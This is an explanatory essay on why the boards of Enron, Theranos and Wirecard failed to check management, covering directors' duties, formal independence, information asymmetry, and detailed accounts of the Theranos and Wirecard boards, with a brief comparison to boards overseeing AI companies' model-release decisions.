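# Why the boards of Enron, Theranos and Wirecard failed to check management, and what that means for AI companies

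## What is a board for, and what makes a director independent?

A company's board of directors appoints its top executives, oversees them and can dismiss them. Shareholders elect the board because the owners of a large company are usually too many and too scattered to watch the executives themselves. The executives, led by a chief executive, run the company from day to day and are its management. Most directors of a large American company are outside directors, meaning they are not executives of the company. They meet a handful of times a year to hear what management has done and vote on what it wants to do next.

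Enron, Theranos and Wirecard all had boards whose members were distinguished, expert or independent by the usual tests. None of the boards stopped management, and outsiders exposed all three companies.

Enron, a Houston company, began with pipelines and power plants and grew into a trader of energy contracts. When it collapsed, it had over 20,000 employees, reported gross revenues above $100 billion and was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). Press reports revealed its off-the-books dealings in October 2001, and it declared bankruptcy on 2 December.

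Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos, a private company, in California in 2003. It sold blood tests that it said needed only a few drops from a fingertip, and investors valued it at about $9 billion in 2014. In October 2015, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Theranos ran most of its tests on conventional machines made by other companies. Theranos dissolved in 2018.

Wirecard, founded in Munich in 1999, processed card payments. It entered the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies, in 2018, three years after the *Financial Times* began questioning its accounts. In June 2020, Wirecard acknowledged that €1.9 billion was missing and filed for insolvency (Langenbucher, Leuz and colleagues, 2020, *What are the wider supervisory implications of the Wirecard case?*).

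### What directors do and what they owe

A board has almost complete legal authority over its company. In Delaware, where most large American companies register, the law places a company's business under the direction of its board. *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide, lists long-term strategy and the hiring and firing of executives among the board's decisions. Some major transactions also need the shareholders' consent. In practice, directors delegate nearly everything. They still choose and pay the senior executives, approve the largest deals (at Enron in 2001, a board committee had to approve any transaction of $75 million or more), oversee the financial statements and assess the outside auditor.

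Directors also give advice, make introductions and lend the company their names, none of which has much to do with oversight. Hambrick, Misangyi and Park (2015), in *The Quad Model for Identifying a Corporate Director's Potential for Effective Monitoring*, note that private companies try hard to recruit prestigious directors in the months before they sell shares to the public, and that investors pay more for the shares of companies that succeed. An older writer on boards called such directors "ornaments on the corporate Christmas tree". But a director who has made some useful introductions may sincerely feel that the job is done.

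American directors owe the company two main duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. They only have to read what is material to the decision, but they must read it critically and not accept management's account blindly. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders, not in their own interests. It also requires an honest effort to see that the company obeys the law, and courts have developed a separate duty of oversight from this requirement.

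Courts enforce these duties lightly. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors acted properly and will not second-guess their decision, even one that turns out badly, unless they failed to take due care, they acted in bad faith, or a majority of them had a conflicting interest. A breach of the duty of care usually requires gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. A Delaware company's charter may also exempt directors from paying damages for breaches of care, but not for disloyalty. Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care* gives the example of a New York court that absolved American Express's directors after they gave up a large tax benefit for no convincing reason.

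The protection weakens when directors stand on both sides of a deal. If most of the board has a conflicting interest, Delaware courts will generally make the directors show that the terms were entirely fair. According to Thomson Reuters' *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors*, a Delaware statute has offered safe harbours since March 2025 for such deals if they meet certain conditions.

This leniency is defensible because shareholders want companies to take risks, and directors who could lose their houses over an honest mistake would take very few. But it leaves a wide gap between what the law expects of directors, which lawyers call the standard of conduct, and what a court will punish, which they call the standard of review. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* sets out this distinction. A board can fall well short of the standard of conduct and never lose a case, so escaping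 liability is weak evidence that directors did their job.

### One board or two

An American company has a single board. The chief executive normally sits on it and often chairs it. Kenneth Lay chaired Enron's board from 1986 until 2002 and was chief executive for most of that time.

A German stock corporation has two boards, and nobody may sit on both. The management board runs the company on its own responsibility. The supervisory board appoints the managers for terms of up to five years, sets their pay and supervises them. In the largest companies, employee representatives fill half of the supervisory board's seats.

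The supervisory board has strong rights to information. It can demand a report on any of the company's affairs at any time, and a single member can require management to deliver one to the full board. The board may also inspect the company's books and assets, expressly including its cash, and may appoint an expert to do this.

Its right to intervene is narrower. It cannot run the company itself, although it can require its consent for certain types of transaction. It can remove a manager before the term ends only for grave cause, such as a gross breach of duty or a vote of no confidence by the shareholders. An American board can ordinarily dismiss its chief executive at any time, with a severance payment. German law also has its own version of the business judgment rule, but it requires directors to prove that they took proper care.

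German law solves part of the problem of independence by barring executives from the supervisory board that oversees them. But this separation also distances supervisory board members from the business, so they rely largely on the management board's reports to understand it. Their right to inspect the cash helps only if someone uses it.

### Who checks the accounts

Management prepares the accounts. An outside accounting firm, the auditor, examines them and gives an opinion on whether they present the company's finances fairly. This requires more than checking that each entry follows the rules. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations pointed to an American appeals court ruling that technical compliance is not enough if the statements as a whole are misleading.

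The company pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to keep its executives happy. This is why boards have an audit committee, which oversees the accounts, the internal controls and the auditor. In listed American companies, the committee now also hires and fires the auditor. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) requires it to have at least three members, all of them independent and able to read financial statements, and at least one must have expertise in accounting or financial management. The board itself decides who meets these requirements. In Germany, the supervisory board engages the auditor, and lawmakers made an audit committee compulsory for listed companies only after Wirecard fell.

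### Independent on paper

*Independence Reconceived* (Hill and Nili, 2023) describes how chief executives in the 1950s picked their own boards, often including the company's bankers and lawyers, for advice rather than independence. About half of directors were company insiders. Then the Penn Central railway collapsed, shortly after its board had approved a $100 million dividend with little idea of the company's condition. Watergate prosecutors later found that hundreds of companies had made illegal political donations without their outside directors' knowledge. Reformers concluded that boards should monitor management, and that the directors who do so should have no ties to it. After Enron, the stock exchanges required a majority of directors to be independent. Today around 85 per cent of the directors of listed American companies count as independent.

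What they have to satisfy is mostly a list of exclusions. Under the NYSE rules a director is not independent if he or she

- has worked for the company within the past three years, or has a close relative who was an executive there in that time;
- has received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months of the past three years, not counting directors' fees;
- works for the company's auditor; or
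- works for a business whose payments to or from the company exceed $1 million or 2 per cent of that business's revenue, whichever is greater.

There are a few similar others, and the board must also declare that the director has no other "material relationship" with the company.

The list identifies ties of employment and money, but it is much worse at identifying friendship, gratitude or awe. Directors' fees do not count against independence, however large they are. The company's gifts to a charity that the director runs also do not count as payments under the numerical test, though the company must disclose large gifts and the board should consider them.

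Delaware's courts instead consider whether a director was independent of particular people for a particular decision, and they sometimes look at social ties. In a 2003 case about the software company Oracle, the judge refused to treat the members of a special committee as independent, and observed that directors are not generally "persons of unusual social bravery". Yet in the same year the same court accepted close friends of the businesswoman Martha Stewart as independent directors of her company. The outcomes differed partly because Oracle's committee had to prove its own independence, whereas in the Stewart case the shareholder who sued had to prove that the directors were not independent.

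### Willing, competent and able to act

A director is formally independent if they have passed a test about their ties to the company. Passing doesn't show that the director is willing to challenge management, has the competence to understand what management is doing, or has the power to do something about it, though people often take it as a sign of all three.

Independence is most often supposed to guarantee that directors are willing to challenge management. Stephen Sanger, a former head of the food company General Mills, was the lead independent director of the bank Wells Fargo when it emerged in 2016 that its staff had opened about two million accounts and credit cards without customers' consent. The board had received regular reports of complaints about sales practices since 2005. The Federal Reserve later wrote to Sanger that he did not appear to have led the independent directors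 in pressing management for more information, even once he knew how serious the problem was. Drawing on cases like this, Hill and Nili argue that independence rules are designed to stop managers from helping themselves at the company's expense. Many disasters instead come from managers who push too hard for what they believe is good for the company, and a director with no ties to them can find that just as persuasive as anyone else.

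Directors also have personal reasons not to challenge a chief executive. Hambrick and colleagues cite a large study of directors who had taken part in moves against management at one company, such as dismissing the chief executive. Fellow directors on their other boards tended to stop asking their opinion and to leave them out of informal meetings. A director who raises a concern also has to research it first and can expect extra meetings afterwards.

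A director's competence depends on the subject. A retired partner of an accounting firm may be able to spot a misleading balance sheet but not know whether an acquisition makes sense or a laboratory device works. Directors also need time to use their competence, and one who first opens the briefing papers on the way to the meeting is not much better prepared than one who cannot understand them.

Power is the easiest of the four to overlook, because the law gives boards so much of it. But whoever holds most of the votes can usually replace the directors, so a board can dismiss a founder who has a majority only if it acts before the founder replaces it. The NYSE exempts companies with a controlling owner like this from having a majority of independent directors, though they still need an independent audit committee. Theranos never listed its shares, so no exchange's rules applied to it.

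The closest published model to this fourfold distinction is the "quad model" of Hambrick and colleagues, whose four qualities are independence (by which they mean real objectivity), expertise, bandwidth (time and attention) and motivation. Their main claim is that the same director must have all four. Suppose that one director understands the accounts but owes her seat to the chief executive, another is objective but knows nothing of finance, and a third is objective and understands the accounts but sits on five other boards. This board looks fine on average, but nobody on it is equipped to catch a fraud. Hambrick and colleagues predict that a single director with all four qualities will make failures less likely, and that two will reduce the risk far more, since colleagues find it harder to dismiss a doubt that two people share.

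Hambrick and colleagues' theory seems right but incomplete, and researchers have only begun to test it. *New sheriff in town* (Hasija, Ellstrand and colleagues, 2025), for instance, applies it to lead independent directors. The theory leaves out power. Hambrick and colleagues also assume that most chief executives mean well, and they concede that one good director may achieve little against a chief executive who does not, which is a serious limitation when the subject is fraud.

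### What directors cannot see for themselves

A mechanic tells a driver that the car's gearbox needs replacing. Only the mechanic has looked inside, and the mechanic earns money from the repair. Economists call this gap in knowledge information asymmetry, and it can exist even when the mechanic is honest. The driver can pay for a second opinion, but will probably do so only if something already seems wrong.

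At almost every meeting, directors depend on management for information, because management usually writes the papers and gives the presentations. Even an honest chief executive condenses heavily to save directors' time, so a dishonest one can leave out bad news and still look considerate. Boards can also question the auditor alone, hire their own advisers, or hold an executive session, which is a meeting without management. All of these take time and use up a little goodwill, and somebody has to ask for them.

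Information asymmetry is therefore a real handicap, but it does not by itself excuse a board. Hambrick and colleagues mention a study of major corporate frauds in which journalists were the first to detect 29 per cent of the cases. They ask why boards couldn't find these frauds if reporters could do so from public sources.

Companies that develop the most capable AI models raise the same question. When management tells the board that a new model is safe to release, the claim comes from people who built the model, ran many of the tests and stand to gain from the release. The directors have to judge that claim largely on evidence management has chosen.

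## What could Theranos's famous directors see and do?

Theranos was not subject to any stock exchange's rules, but Delaware law required it to have a board, and by 2014 few American companies had a more famous one. All its outside directors were co-opted, meaning that they joined after the current chief executive took office, as almost all directors do at a company still run by its founder.

### The board that nearly dismissed her

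Elizabeth Holmes was 19 when she left Stanford to start Theranos. She first approached investors who knew medical diagnostics, and they turned her away. According to Xconomy's *Inside the House of Lies at Theranos* (2019), the early money came instead through family, friends and people at Stanford. One of these contacts led her to Donald Lucas, a veteran investor who had mentored Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison. Lucas was in his late seventies when he agreed to invest and chair the board, and he came to treat Holmes like a granddaughter.

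This early board still came closer to stopping Holmes than its successor did. John Carreyrou, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who later exposed Theranos, gives an account in his book *Bad Blood*. In March 2008, two employees told a director, Tom Brodeen, that the revenue forecasts Holmes was giving the board were hugely exaggerated and made no sense for a company with an unfinished product. Four men agreed to remove her as chief executive. Carreyrou told a Stanford audience that they thought the company "needed to be led by an adult" (Waikar, 2018). Over two hours, Holmes persuaded them to let her stay, admitting that there were problems with her management and promising to be more open.

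These directors had the power to dismiss Elizabeth Holmes, and two people inside the company had specifically alleged that the directors themselves were receiving false forecasts. The directors seem to have treated this as a sign of her immaturity, which a promise could correct, but somebody could have checked whether the forecasts had any basis.

### Shultz and his friends

In July 2011, Holmes met George Shultz at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. The meeting was scheduled for ten minutes and lasted two and a half hours. Shultz had been Secretary of State, of the Treasury and of Labor, and had run the engineering company Bechtel. He joined the board that month and said he was struck by Holmes's "purity of motivation". *A singular board at Theranos* (Parloff, 2014) reports that, according to Holmes, the two had met at least once a week since then. It also reports that Shultz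 had introduced nearly all the other outside directors to the company, so most of the directors who had heard the 2008 complaint had left by 2014.

Theranos had 12 directors in October 2015, according to Reingold (2015), in *Theranos' board*. Two were its own executives: Holmes and Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, the president and chief operating officer, who was also her romantic partner for much of this time. The ten outside directors were

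- three former cabinet secretaries: Shultz, Henry Kissinger (State) and William Perry (Defense);
- two former senators, Sam Nunn and William Frist;
- two retired commanders, Admiral Gary Roughead of the Navy and General James Mattis of the Marines;
- two former chief executives, Richard Kovacevich of the bank Wells Fargo and Riley Bechtel of Bechtel; and
- an epidemiologist, William Foege, who had once directed the Centers for Disease Control.

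Frist and Foege both knew medicine, although people often say that nobody on the board did. Frist was a heart-transplant surgeon and still had his licence. Foege had spent his career in public health, but he was 79 and retired, and he was not among the directors Parloff listed in June 2014. When Reingold criticised the board's lack of relevant expertise, a Theranos spokesperson pointed to both men, to a "renowned engineer" (presumably Perry) and to a separate medical advisory board.

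The narrower criticism holds up better. Theranos claimed its machine could run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood, and judging that claim takes someone who has validated laboratory equipment. A surgeon reads test results but rarely has to establish whether the analyser works. Reingold also found that no director had formal training in accounting or auditing, though one had run Wells Fargo and could presumably read a set of accounts.

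Even the right expertise might not have been enough. Channing Robertson, a Stanford professor and one of Holmes's earliest supporters, also served as a director. Reed Kathrein, a lawyer who sued Theranos for several investors, told ABC News that Robertson was the person who "would have known the right questions to ask". Yet when Kathrein questioned him under oath in May 2018, two months after regulators had charged the company with fraud, Robertson still believed in Theranos. Kathrein also said that Holmes paid Robertson more than any Theranos employee, though his view of Robertson's motives deserves some caution because he was suing the company.

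### What the names bought

The directors' reputations helped Theranos most with the press and with investors. Parloff wrote in *Fortune* that Theranos might have the most illustrious board, in terms of public service, in American corporate history. His cover story on Holmes for the magazine said that Theranos offered 200 tests without a syringe. *How Theranos Misled Me* (Parloff, 2015) later called this a "whopping false statement". By then Theranos had put the cover story in the binders it sent to potential investors, so those looking for reassurance could find it in an article based on misleading information from the company.

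The investors were mostly very rich and new to blood testing. Dark Daily, a newsletter for the laboratory industry, lists the Walton family with $150 million, Rupert Murdoch with $125 million, and the families of Betsy DeVos and of the Cox media company with $100 million each. Carreyrou says no venture capital firm with expertise in health care invested. The directors' fame probably took the place of technical checks for some investors, but the false claims that regulators later identified as important to investors were about the technology, contracts with shops and the military, and revenue.

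Theranos signed contracts with its two big retail partners, the pharmacy chain Walgreens and a large grocery chain, in 2010. Shultz joined the board the following year, so its directors' fame did not win Theranos those contracts.

Mattis tried to help Theranos with the military before he became a director. Shen (2016), in *Donald Trump's New Defense Secretary Will Keep Ties with Theranos*, describes how a regulatory expert in the Department of Defense contacted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about the company in 2012. Holmes asked Mattis to help correct the regulators' information. He forwarded the exchange to other officers and remarked that a year had passed and the device was still not in use. He apparently took the expert's doubts for red tape.

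### A hundred votes a share

Holmes both ran the company and chaired its board. In late 2013, Theranos had about $30 million left, enough for a few months, and she needed to raise far more. Selling new shares would shrink her own stake. According to a complaint against her by the SEC (2018), the American securities regulator, she persuaded the board and the shareholders in early 2014 to create a new class of shares that only she would receive, each carrying 100 votes. The shareholders had a few days to consider the proposal.

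Afterwards, Holmes owned just over half of the shares and more than 99 per cent of the votes. If half the shares carry 100 votes each and the other half carry one vote each, the holder of the first half has 100 of every 101 votes. Carreyrou dates the resolution to December 2013 and gives her 99.7 per cent, perhaps because he counted the shares differently. He adds that the board could no longer reach a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting, without her. Holmes could therefore replace directors who turned against her, or prevent them from voting by staying away.

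Carreyrou calls it a "make-believe" board for this reason, and the term fairly describes its power to dismiss Holmes after the resolution. But the board had to agree to the resolution first, because Delaware law generally requires directors to propose a change like this before shareholders can vote on it. George Shultz and most of his friends were already directors. If they had refused, Holmes might have used her existing shares to replace them. But she had only a few months' cash in the bank and was about to ask investors for hundreds of millions of dollars, and a public quarrel with Shultz would have put that funding at risk.

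The directors also had some powers that didn't depend on votes. Any director of a Delaware company may inspect its books for a purpose related to the job. Any of them could have asked to speak privately with the head of the laboratory. Directors whose names had helped make the company credible could also have resigned and explained why, and Holmes could not have used her shares to stop them.

### One source of information

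Holmes and Balwani were the only senior executives for most of the company's life, and Holmes dealt with the board. Directors had no independent-minded finance chief or head of research to call. At Holmes's trial in September 2021, a prosecutor asked Mattis where he had learned about the blood-testing devices. Mattis named Holmes and added, "I had no other source of information on it" (Ordonez, 2021, *Former Theranos board member, investor testifies against Elizabeth Holmes*).

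Mattis met Holmes in about 2011, when she pricked his finger backstage before he gave a speech in San Francisco. He thought the device could save soldiers' lives. He joined the board in 2013, a few months after retiring from the Marines, and invested $85,000 of his own savings. *Former US defense secretary testifies in Holmes fraud trial* (Liedtke, 2021) reports that Holmes wanted him to teach her about leadership and building a team. Theranos paid him $150,000 a year, though he testified that he had offered to serve without pay. Because the money was a director's fee, it would not have affected his formal independence.

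In October 2013, Mattis attended a board meeting at which Holmes gave an upbeat report on the technology. When a prosecutor later asked whether he had known that Theranos routinely relied on other manufacturers' machines, he said that knowing this "would've tempered my enthusiasm significantly", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Defense Chief Trusted Holmes, Says He Was Misled on Theranos* (2021). He recalled that by early 2016 he was torn between his instinct to support Holmes and his doubts after the press revelations. He told the jury he couldn't understand why "such fundamental issues" were surprising the board. On cross-examination, he agreed that he had no scientific or engineering background and couldn't evaluate the technology himself.

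He didn't know how little of its testing Theranos did on its own devices. The company offered patients more than 200 tests. The SEC alleged that it ran at most 12 of them on a device of its own, an older model, and another 50 to 60 on commercial analysers that its engineers had altered to take small samples. It ran the other hundred or more on the same sort of equipment that other laboratories used, or sent them elsewhere. The miniLab, the new device that was supposed to do everything, was never used to test patients' blood.

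Management worked hard to hide this. In a separate complaint against Balwani, the SEC (2018) alleged that he made laboratory staff use code names for the outside machines so that colleagues elsewhere in the company wouldn't know about them. When Walgreens executives visited in 2013, Holmes led them through a room full of miniLabs set up for show, and Theranos secretly tested some of their blood on other companies' machines. A director on the same tour would probably have been just as impressed.

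Some of the most damaging facts were in documents that Theranos already had. The FDA wrote to the company in late 2013 and 2014 that its analyser and tests needed clearance or approval, while Holmes was telling investors that she sought approval voluntarily. Theranos recorded little more than $100,000 of revenue in 2014, compared with the more than $100 million it forecast to investors, and it gave the real figures to the firm that valued its shares. If the directors had asked for the FDA correspondence and the revenue to date, they would have received either the information or a refusal, which would also have been informative.

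One director did hear some of the bad news. According to the SEC, Holmes told an unnamed director in June 2014 that she was thinking of ending the arrangement with the grocery chain. That autumn, she told investors that Theranos would be in more than 100 of the chain's shops by January. It is unclear whether the director knew what she was telling investors.

The technology was also easier to check than its complexity suggests. The board could have had blood taken from the same people by finger and from the arm, sent the second sample to a hospital laboratory and compared the results. Hunter, a laboratory consultant working for Walgreens, proposed a comparison of this kind years before the fraud came to light, and Carreyrou reports that Holmes refused. She also refused to let Hunter see the laboratory. Mattis had the same idea in 2013. He wanted to put Theranos's devices on naval ships and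 run them alongside approved equipment to find out whether they were faster or more accurate. Although he couldn't evaluate the technology, he had worked out how to test it. The Navy pilot never took place, but his own board could then have insisted on a test.

Several other directors had testified four years earlier, in a lawsuit against Theranos by Partner Fund Management, an investment fund that had put $96 million into the company. Bloomberg (2017) reports that Roughead knew Theranos sometimes used other companies' machines. He learned only from the press that it used them extensively, and even then he didn't ask Holmes whether her own system worked. Shultz had assumed that it worked. "I didn't probe into it," he testified. "It didn't occur to me."

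MedCity News' *Theranos board* includes two more answers. Roughead said he lacked the information to tell whether the allegations were true. Shultz said, "Since I didn't know, I didn't have anything to look into." That reasoning is backwards, because directors usually need to look into allegations when they don't know whether they are true.

### The grandson's warning

Shultz's answer is harder to accept because his grandson Tyler Shultz had warned him about the company. Tyler joined Theranos in 2013, after meeting Holmes at his grandfather's house. He came to believe that the devices were unreliable and that the company was discarding inconvenient results from its quality checks. In April 2014, he emailed his concerns to Holmes. Balwani replied contemptuously, and Tyler resigned. He took the matter to his grandfather, who believed Holmes.

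In his own deposition, Tyler said that Holmes had told his grandfather things that were "just completely factually not true". He said the biggest was her claim that Theranos could run hundreds of tests on a single drop of blood. She also led people to think one device could run several tests at once, he said, when Theranos calibrated each device to run one test at a time. Erika Cheung, a colleague who shared his doubts, testified that executives often told staff to hide things from regulators, suppliers and visitors. She eventually complained to federal regulators.

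George Shultz was in a difficult position. Tyler was in his early twenties and in his first job, while Holmes was a friend whom Shultz saw every week and whom the press was starting to call a genius. Shultz may have thought that a junior employee had misunderstood a complicated machine. But Tyler's claims were specific and concerned medical results that patients relied on. That made them a red flag, a fact that should lead a director to investigate. Without deciding whether Tyler or Holmes was right, Shultz could have asked his fellow directors to have an outsider look at the quality-control records.

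Theranos went on testing patients for about two more years. In September 2014, five months after Tyler resigned, Brittany Gould took a Theranos blood test at a Walgreens in Arizona. She had already had three miscarriages, and the result indicated a fourth. Tests elsewhere confirmed that the result was wrong, and she later had a healthy daughter. She told the jury about it the same week that Mattis testified.

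### After the *Journal*'s story

Carreyrou published his first article on 15 October 2015. Two weeks later, the public learned that Theranos had cut its board from 12 members to five. According to Fortune (2015), the five were Holmes, Balwani, Bechtel, Mattis and David Boies, a well-known trial lawyer who was already advising the company. Shultz, Kissinger and most of the other famous directors moved to a new "board of counselors", which could advise management but had no authority over it.

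Theranos said it had made the change in July, long before the bad publicity. This is hard to reconcile with what its spokesperson told Reingold on the day the first article appeared. The spokesperson defended the board of directors by saying its members included an epidemiologist (Foege) and a nationally recognised physician (Frist), neither of whom was among the five.

Whatever the date, the new board was less able to check Holmes than the old one. She and Balwani held two of its five seats, and the company's outside lawyer held a third. Mattis and Bechtel held the other two, and Bechtel had invested $6 million. The board responded to the allegations by saying it stood "wholeheartedly behind the management". Nothing suggests that it had commissioned an independent test in the two weeks since the article, and completing one in that time would have been difficult.

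In July 2016, federal regulators barred Holmes for two years from running a medical laboratory, and Theranos eventually had to correct or void nearly a million test results. Mattis was still a director in December 2016, when Donald Trump chose him as Secretary of Defense. He told the jury that he had lost faith in Holmes by then but couldn't say exactly when.

### The convictions, and the directors as victims

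In March 2018, the SEC charged Theranos, Holmes and Balwani with raising more than $700 million through what it called an elaborate, years-long fraud. It charged none of the outside directors. Holmes settled without admitting or denying the allegations. According to the SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018), she paid $500,000, returned 18.9 million shares, gave up her voting control and accepted a ten-year ban from serving as an officer or director of a public company. The board had let her have that voting control.

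In January 2022, a jury found Holmes guilty on four of 11 counts, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Court unanimously denies Theranos CEO's request for rehearing on fraud conviction*. All four concerned investors, and the jury acquitted her of defrauding patients. She was sentenced to about 11 years. Another jury convicted Balwani, who received nearly 13. A federal appeals court upheld both convictions and sentences in February 2025, according to *Elizabeth Holmes Loses 9th Circ. Appeal Over Theranos Fraud* (Atkins, 2025). The court later refused to rehear Holmes's case. The Supreme Court has since declined to hear Balwani's case, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*.

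*Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence* (Dunn and Deliso, 2026) reported in January 2026 that Holmes had also asked President Trump to shorten her sentence. Her release date was then 30 December 2031. In late 2026 she is still in federal custody and is due to move to a halfway house in Texas on 23 August 2027, according to WPXI's *Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes will transfer to halfway house in 2027* (2026).

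The verdict partly supports the idea that the directors were also victims. Holmes lied to people who stood to lose far more than a board fee, and large companies with their own advisers believed her. Mattis and Bechtel invested their own money, which they probably would not have done if they had known the truth. Carreyrou doubts that any law could reliably catch someone determined to lie.

But the jury did not decide whether Holmes had defrauded her board, and the directors' evidence is mixed. Mattis testified that Holmes had misled him. Partner Fund Management, which was suing Theranos for fraud, also argued that the company had deceived its directors about how it ran its tests. Theranos replied in 2017 that none of the three former directors who had given depositions claimed to have been misled. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but Shultz and Roughead had described how little they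 asked, and Roughead already knew part of the truth.

The defence that Holmes deceived the directors is strongest for a director like Mattis before October 2015. Nobody is known to have warned him as Tyler warned Shultz, and he believed Holmes, who was a skilled liar. But her deception does not explain why he relied on her alone for two years while patients were using the product, particularly after he had thought of a way to test it. The defence is weaker for Shultz, because Tyler, an eyewitness in his own family, accused Holmes, and Shultz chose to believe her.

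From October 2015, hardly any director could cite a lack of scientific training as a defence. Carreyrou had published the central allegation, that Theranos ran most of its tests on other companies' machines. A director could follow it up by asking for a list of the tests and the machine that ran each one.

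## Why did Wirecard's supervisory board not find the missing €1.9 billion?

Wirecard should have been easier to check than Theranos. It published its accounts, and EY, one of the world's four largest accounting firms, audited them every year. The missing asset was cash, and a bank can confirm by letter whether it holds a customer's money. German law also expressly allowed the supervisory board to inspect the company's cash.

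Two former members of the board have told a committee of inquiry of the Bundestag, the German parliament, what happened. The committee's *Stenografisches Protokoll der 6. Sitzung* (2020) contains the testimony of Tina Kleingarn, a member from June 2016 until the end of 2017. Its *Stenografisches Protokoll der 30. Sitzung* (2021) contains that of Thomas Eichelmann, who joined in June 2019 and chaired the board when the company collapsed. Both had reputations to protect and faced possible civil claims, so they had reason to stress how hard they had pushed management.

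### Profits that stayed in Asia

When a customer pays by card, a licensed company called an acquirer collects the money and passes it to the shop, minus a fee. Wirecard said that in countries where it lacked the necessary licences, it referred its customers to local partners that had them, and that the partners paid it a commission. It called this third-party acquiring. The three main partners were Al Alam in Dubai, PayEasy in the Philippines and Senjo in Singapore. According to Wirecard's accounts, they brought in about half of the group's revenue and most of its profit.

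If a shop goes bust before it delivers, the acquirer may also have to cover its customers' refunds. Wirecard said it left its commissions in trust accounts in Asia to protect its partners against such losses. It said a trustee held the money, but counted it as its own cash. The profits from its most lucrative business therefore never had to arrive in Germany. By the end of 2019, the accounts supposedly held €1.9 billion, about a quarter of Wirecard's total assets.

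Eichelmann told the Bundestag committee that there are two ways to test a business like this. One is to check the cash by writing from the auditor's own office to the bank's head office, which replies directly to the auditor. The other is to check the sales behind the cash by writing to the business partners in a sample of transactions. In both cases the company must not handle the letters. A company can forge a bank statement fairly easily, but it would find it much harder to forge a head office's reply to a letter it has never seen.

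A supervisory board would not normally write these letters, but it could ask the auditor whether anyone had written them and what the replies were, or appoint its own expert to write them. It could also have asked simpler questions. Florian Toncar, a member of the committee, said that much of the partner business ran through a subsidiary in Dubai whose own accounts nobody audited. Kleingarn didn't know whether the board had been aware of this. She also said the board had never discussed whether Wirecard's margins in this business differed from its competitors', though she doubted that any competitor would have disclosed theirs.

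### A small board without famous names

The members of Wirecard's supervisory board were businesspeople, not celebrities. For years there were only three, the legal minimum, and none represented employees. They were Wulf Matthias, a banker who had chaired the board since 2008, Alfons Henseler, a management consultant, and Stefan Klestil, an investor in payment companies. In 2016, Matthias had the board enlarged to five. One new member was an executive at the software company SAP, and the other was Kleingarn, who had worked on acquisitions for about 20 years and had long experience of corporate lending.

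On paper, the board had members who understood payments and finance, but it had no audit committee until 2019. Wirecard disclosed this departure from the German governance code every year, so any investor could have known about it.

Wirecard's prestige came partly from joining the DAX, Germany's main share index, in September 2018, and from EY, which had approved its accounts without qualification for about a decade. It also had well-connected friends. When a minister of state from the federal government visited its headquarters in November 2018, the guests included a former premier of Bavaria and a former head of the Bavarian police. In February 2019, the financial regulator, BaFin, banned investors for two months from making new bets that Wirecard's shares would fall. Eichelmann, a former finance chief of the Frankfurt stock exchange's operator, knew of no other such ban for a single company.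 He took it as a "seal of quality", kept the Wirecard shares he owned and joined the supervisory board a few months later.

Matthias recruited Kleingarn to the board. They had met through a contact in Frankfurt and later rented rooms in the same shared office. Before accepting, she asked him about the Zatarra report, in which anonymous investors betting against Wirecard had accused it of fraud and money laundering in early 2016. He assured her that there was nothing in it and that the auditor was dealing with it. Although she had no ties to management and would have passed any test of formal independence, she was satisfied with his answer and inquired no further.

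### What Kleingarn could not get

Markus Braun, the chief executive, was also Wirecard's largest shareholder, with about 7 per cent. Jan Marsalek, the chief operating officer, ran the partner business and presented it to the board in November 2016, at Kleingarn's second regular meeting. He explained who the partners were and how they shared the risks with Wirecard, and answered the members' questions. The trust accounts did not come up. Kleingarn said the presentation was about operations rather than the balance sheet.

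She soon found that she had to press the company repeatedly for information. When management wanted approval for an acquisition, its papers often contained too little detail, and the board sometimes had only 24 hours to decide. Members who sent in questions received partial answers and had to ask again. She could not recall the board refusing a single acquisition during her time on it.

Kleingarn was more stubborn about loan guarantees. Wirecard's banking subsidiary wanted to lend to several companies, and the parent company had to guarantee the loans, which required the supervisory board's consent. The first request arrived in late December 2016, with a plea to approve it before the year ended. Two more followed early in 2017. She had spent years making such loans and expected to see the borrower's past results, the security for the loan and a repayment plan. After months of questions she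 still didn't understand the requests, so she voted against them.

In March 2017, she told Braun that the information was inadequate and proposed minimum requirements for such papers. He agreed readily and asked her not to overburden the organisation, but little changed. She also wanted an experienced chief operating officer from outside, because she thought Marsalek was more of a salesman, but Braun thought Wirecard was so unusual that no outsider could do the job.

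A much stronger warning came a few weeks later. EY was due to approve the 2016 accounts on 5 April. Kleingarn had asked Matthias several times whether the audit was going well, and he had relayed assurances from the finance chief and the auditor. She insisted on a preparatory meeting with EY anyway. At that meeting, about a week before the deadline, the auditors said they might not be able to give their opinion because information was missing, particularly about the partner business. Kleingarn told the Bundestag committee that she almost fell off her chair.

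The company delivered at the last minute and EY signed. The board met the auditors about a month later to discuss what had gone wrong. Kleingarn wanted a similar meeting with management, at an extraordinary session if necessary, but most of her colleagues evidently felt less need for one, and it did not take place.

The supervisory board's annual report to shareholders mentioned none of this. The company's lawyers had drafted it, and the board did not control even what it said about the board's own work. Kleingarn noticed that the draft said management regularly discussed its quarterly and half-yearly reports with the board, and pointed out that this had not happened. Matthias confirmed that the sentence would change, but the published version still contained it.

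### The price of an audit committee

Kleingarn had argued for an audit committee almost from the start. All the executives normally attended full meetings of the supervisory board, whereas a committee could meet separately with the auditor, or with the finance chief and the staff who prepared the figures. A law firm gave her and Matthias a survey showing that nearly all comparable German companies had such a committee. She raised the subject repeatedly, without success.

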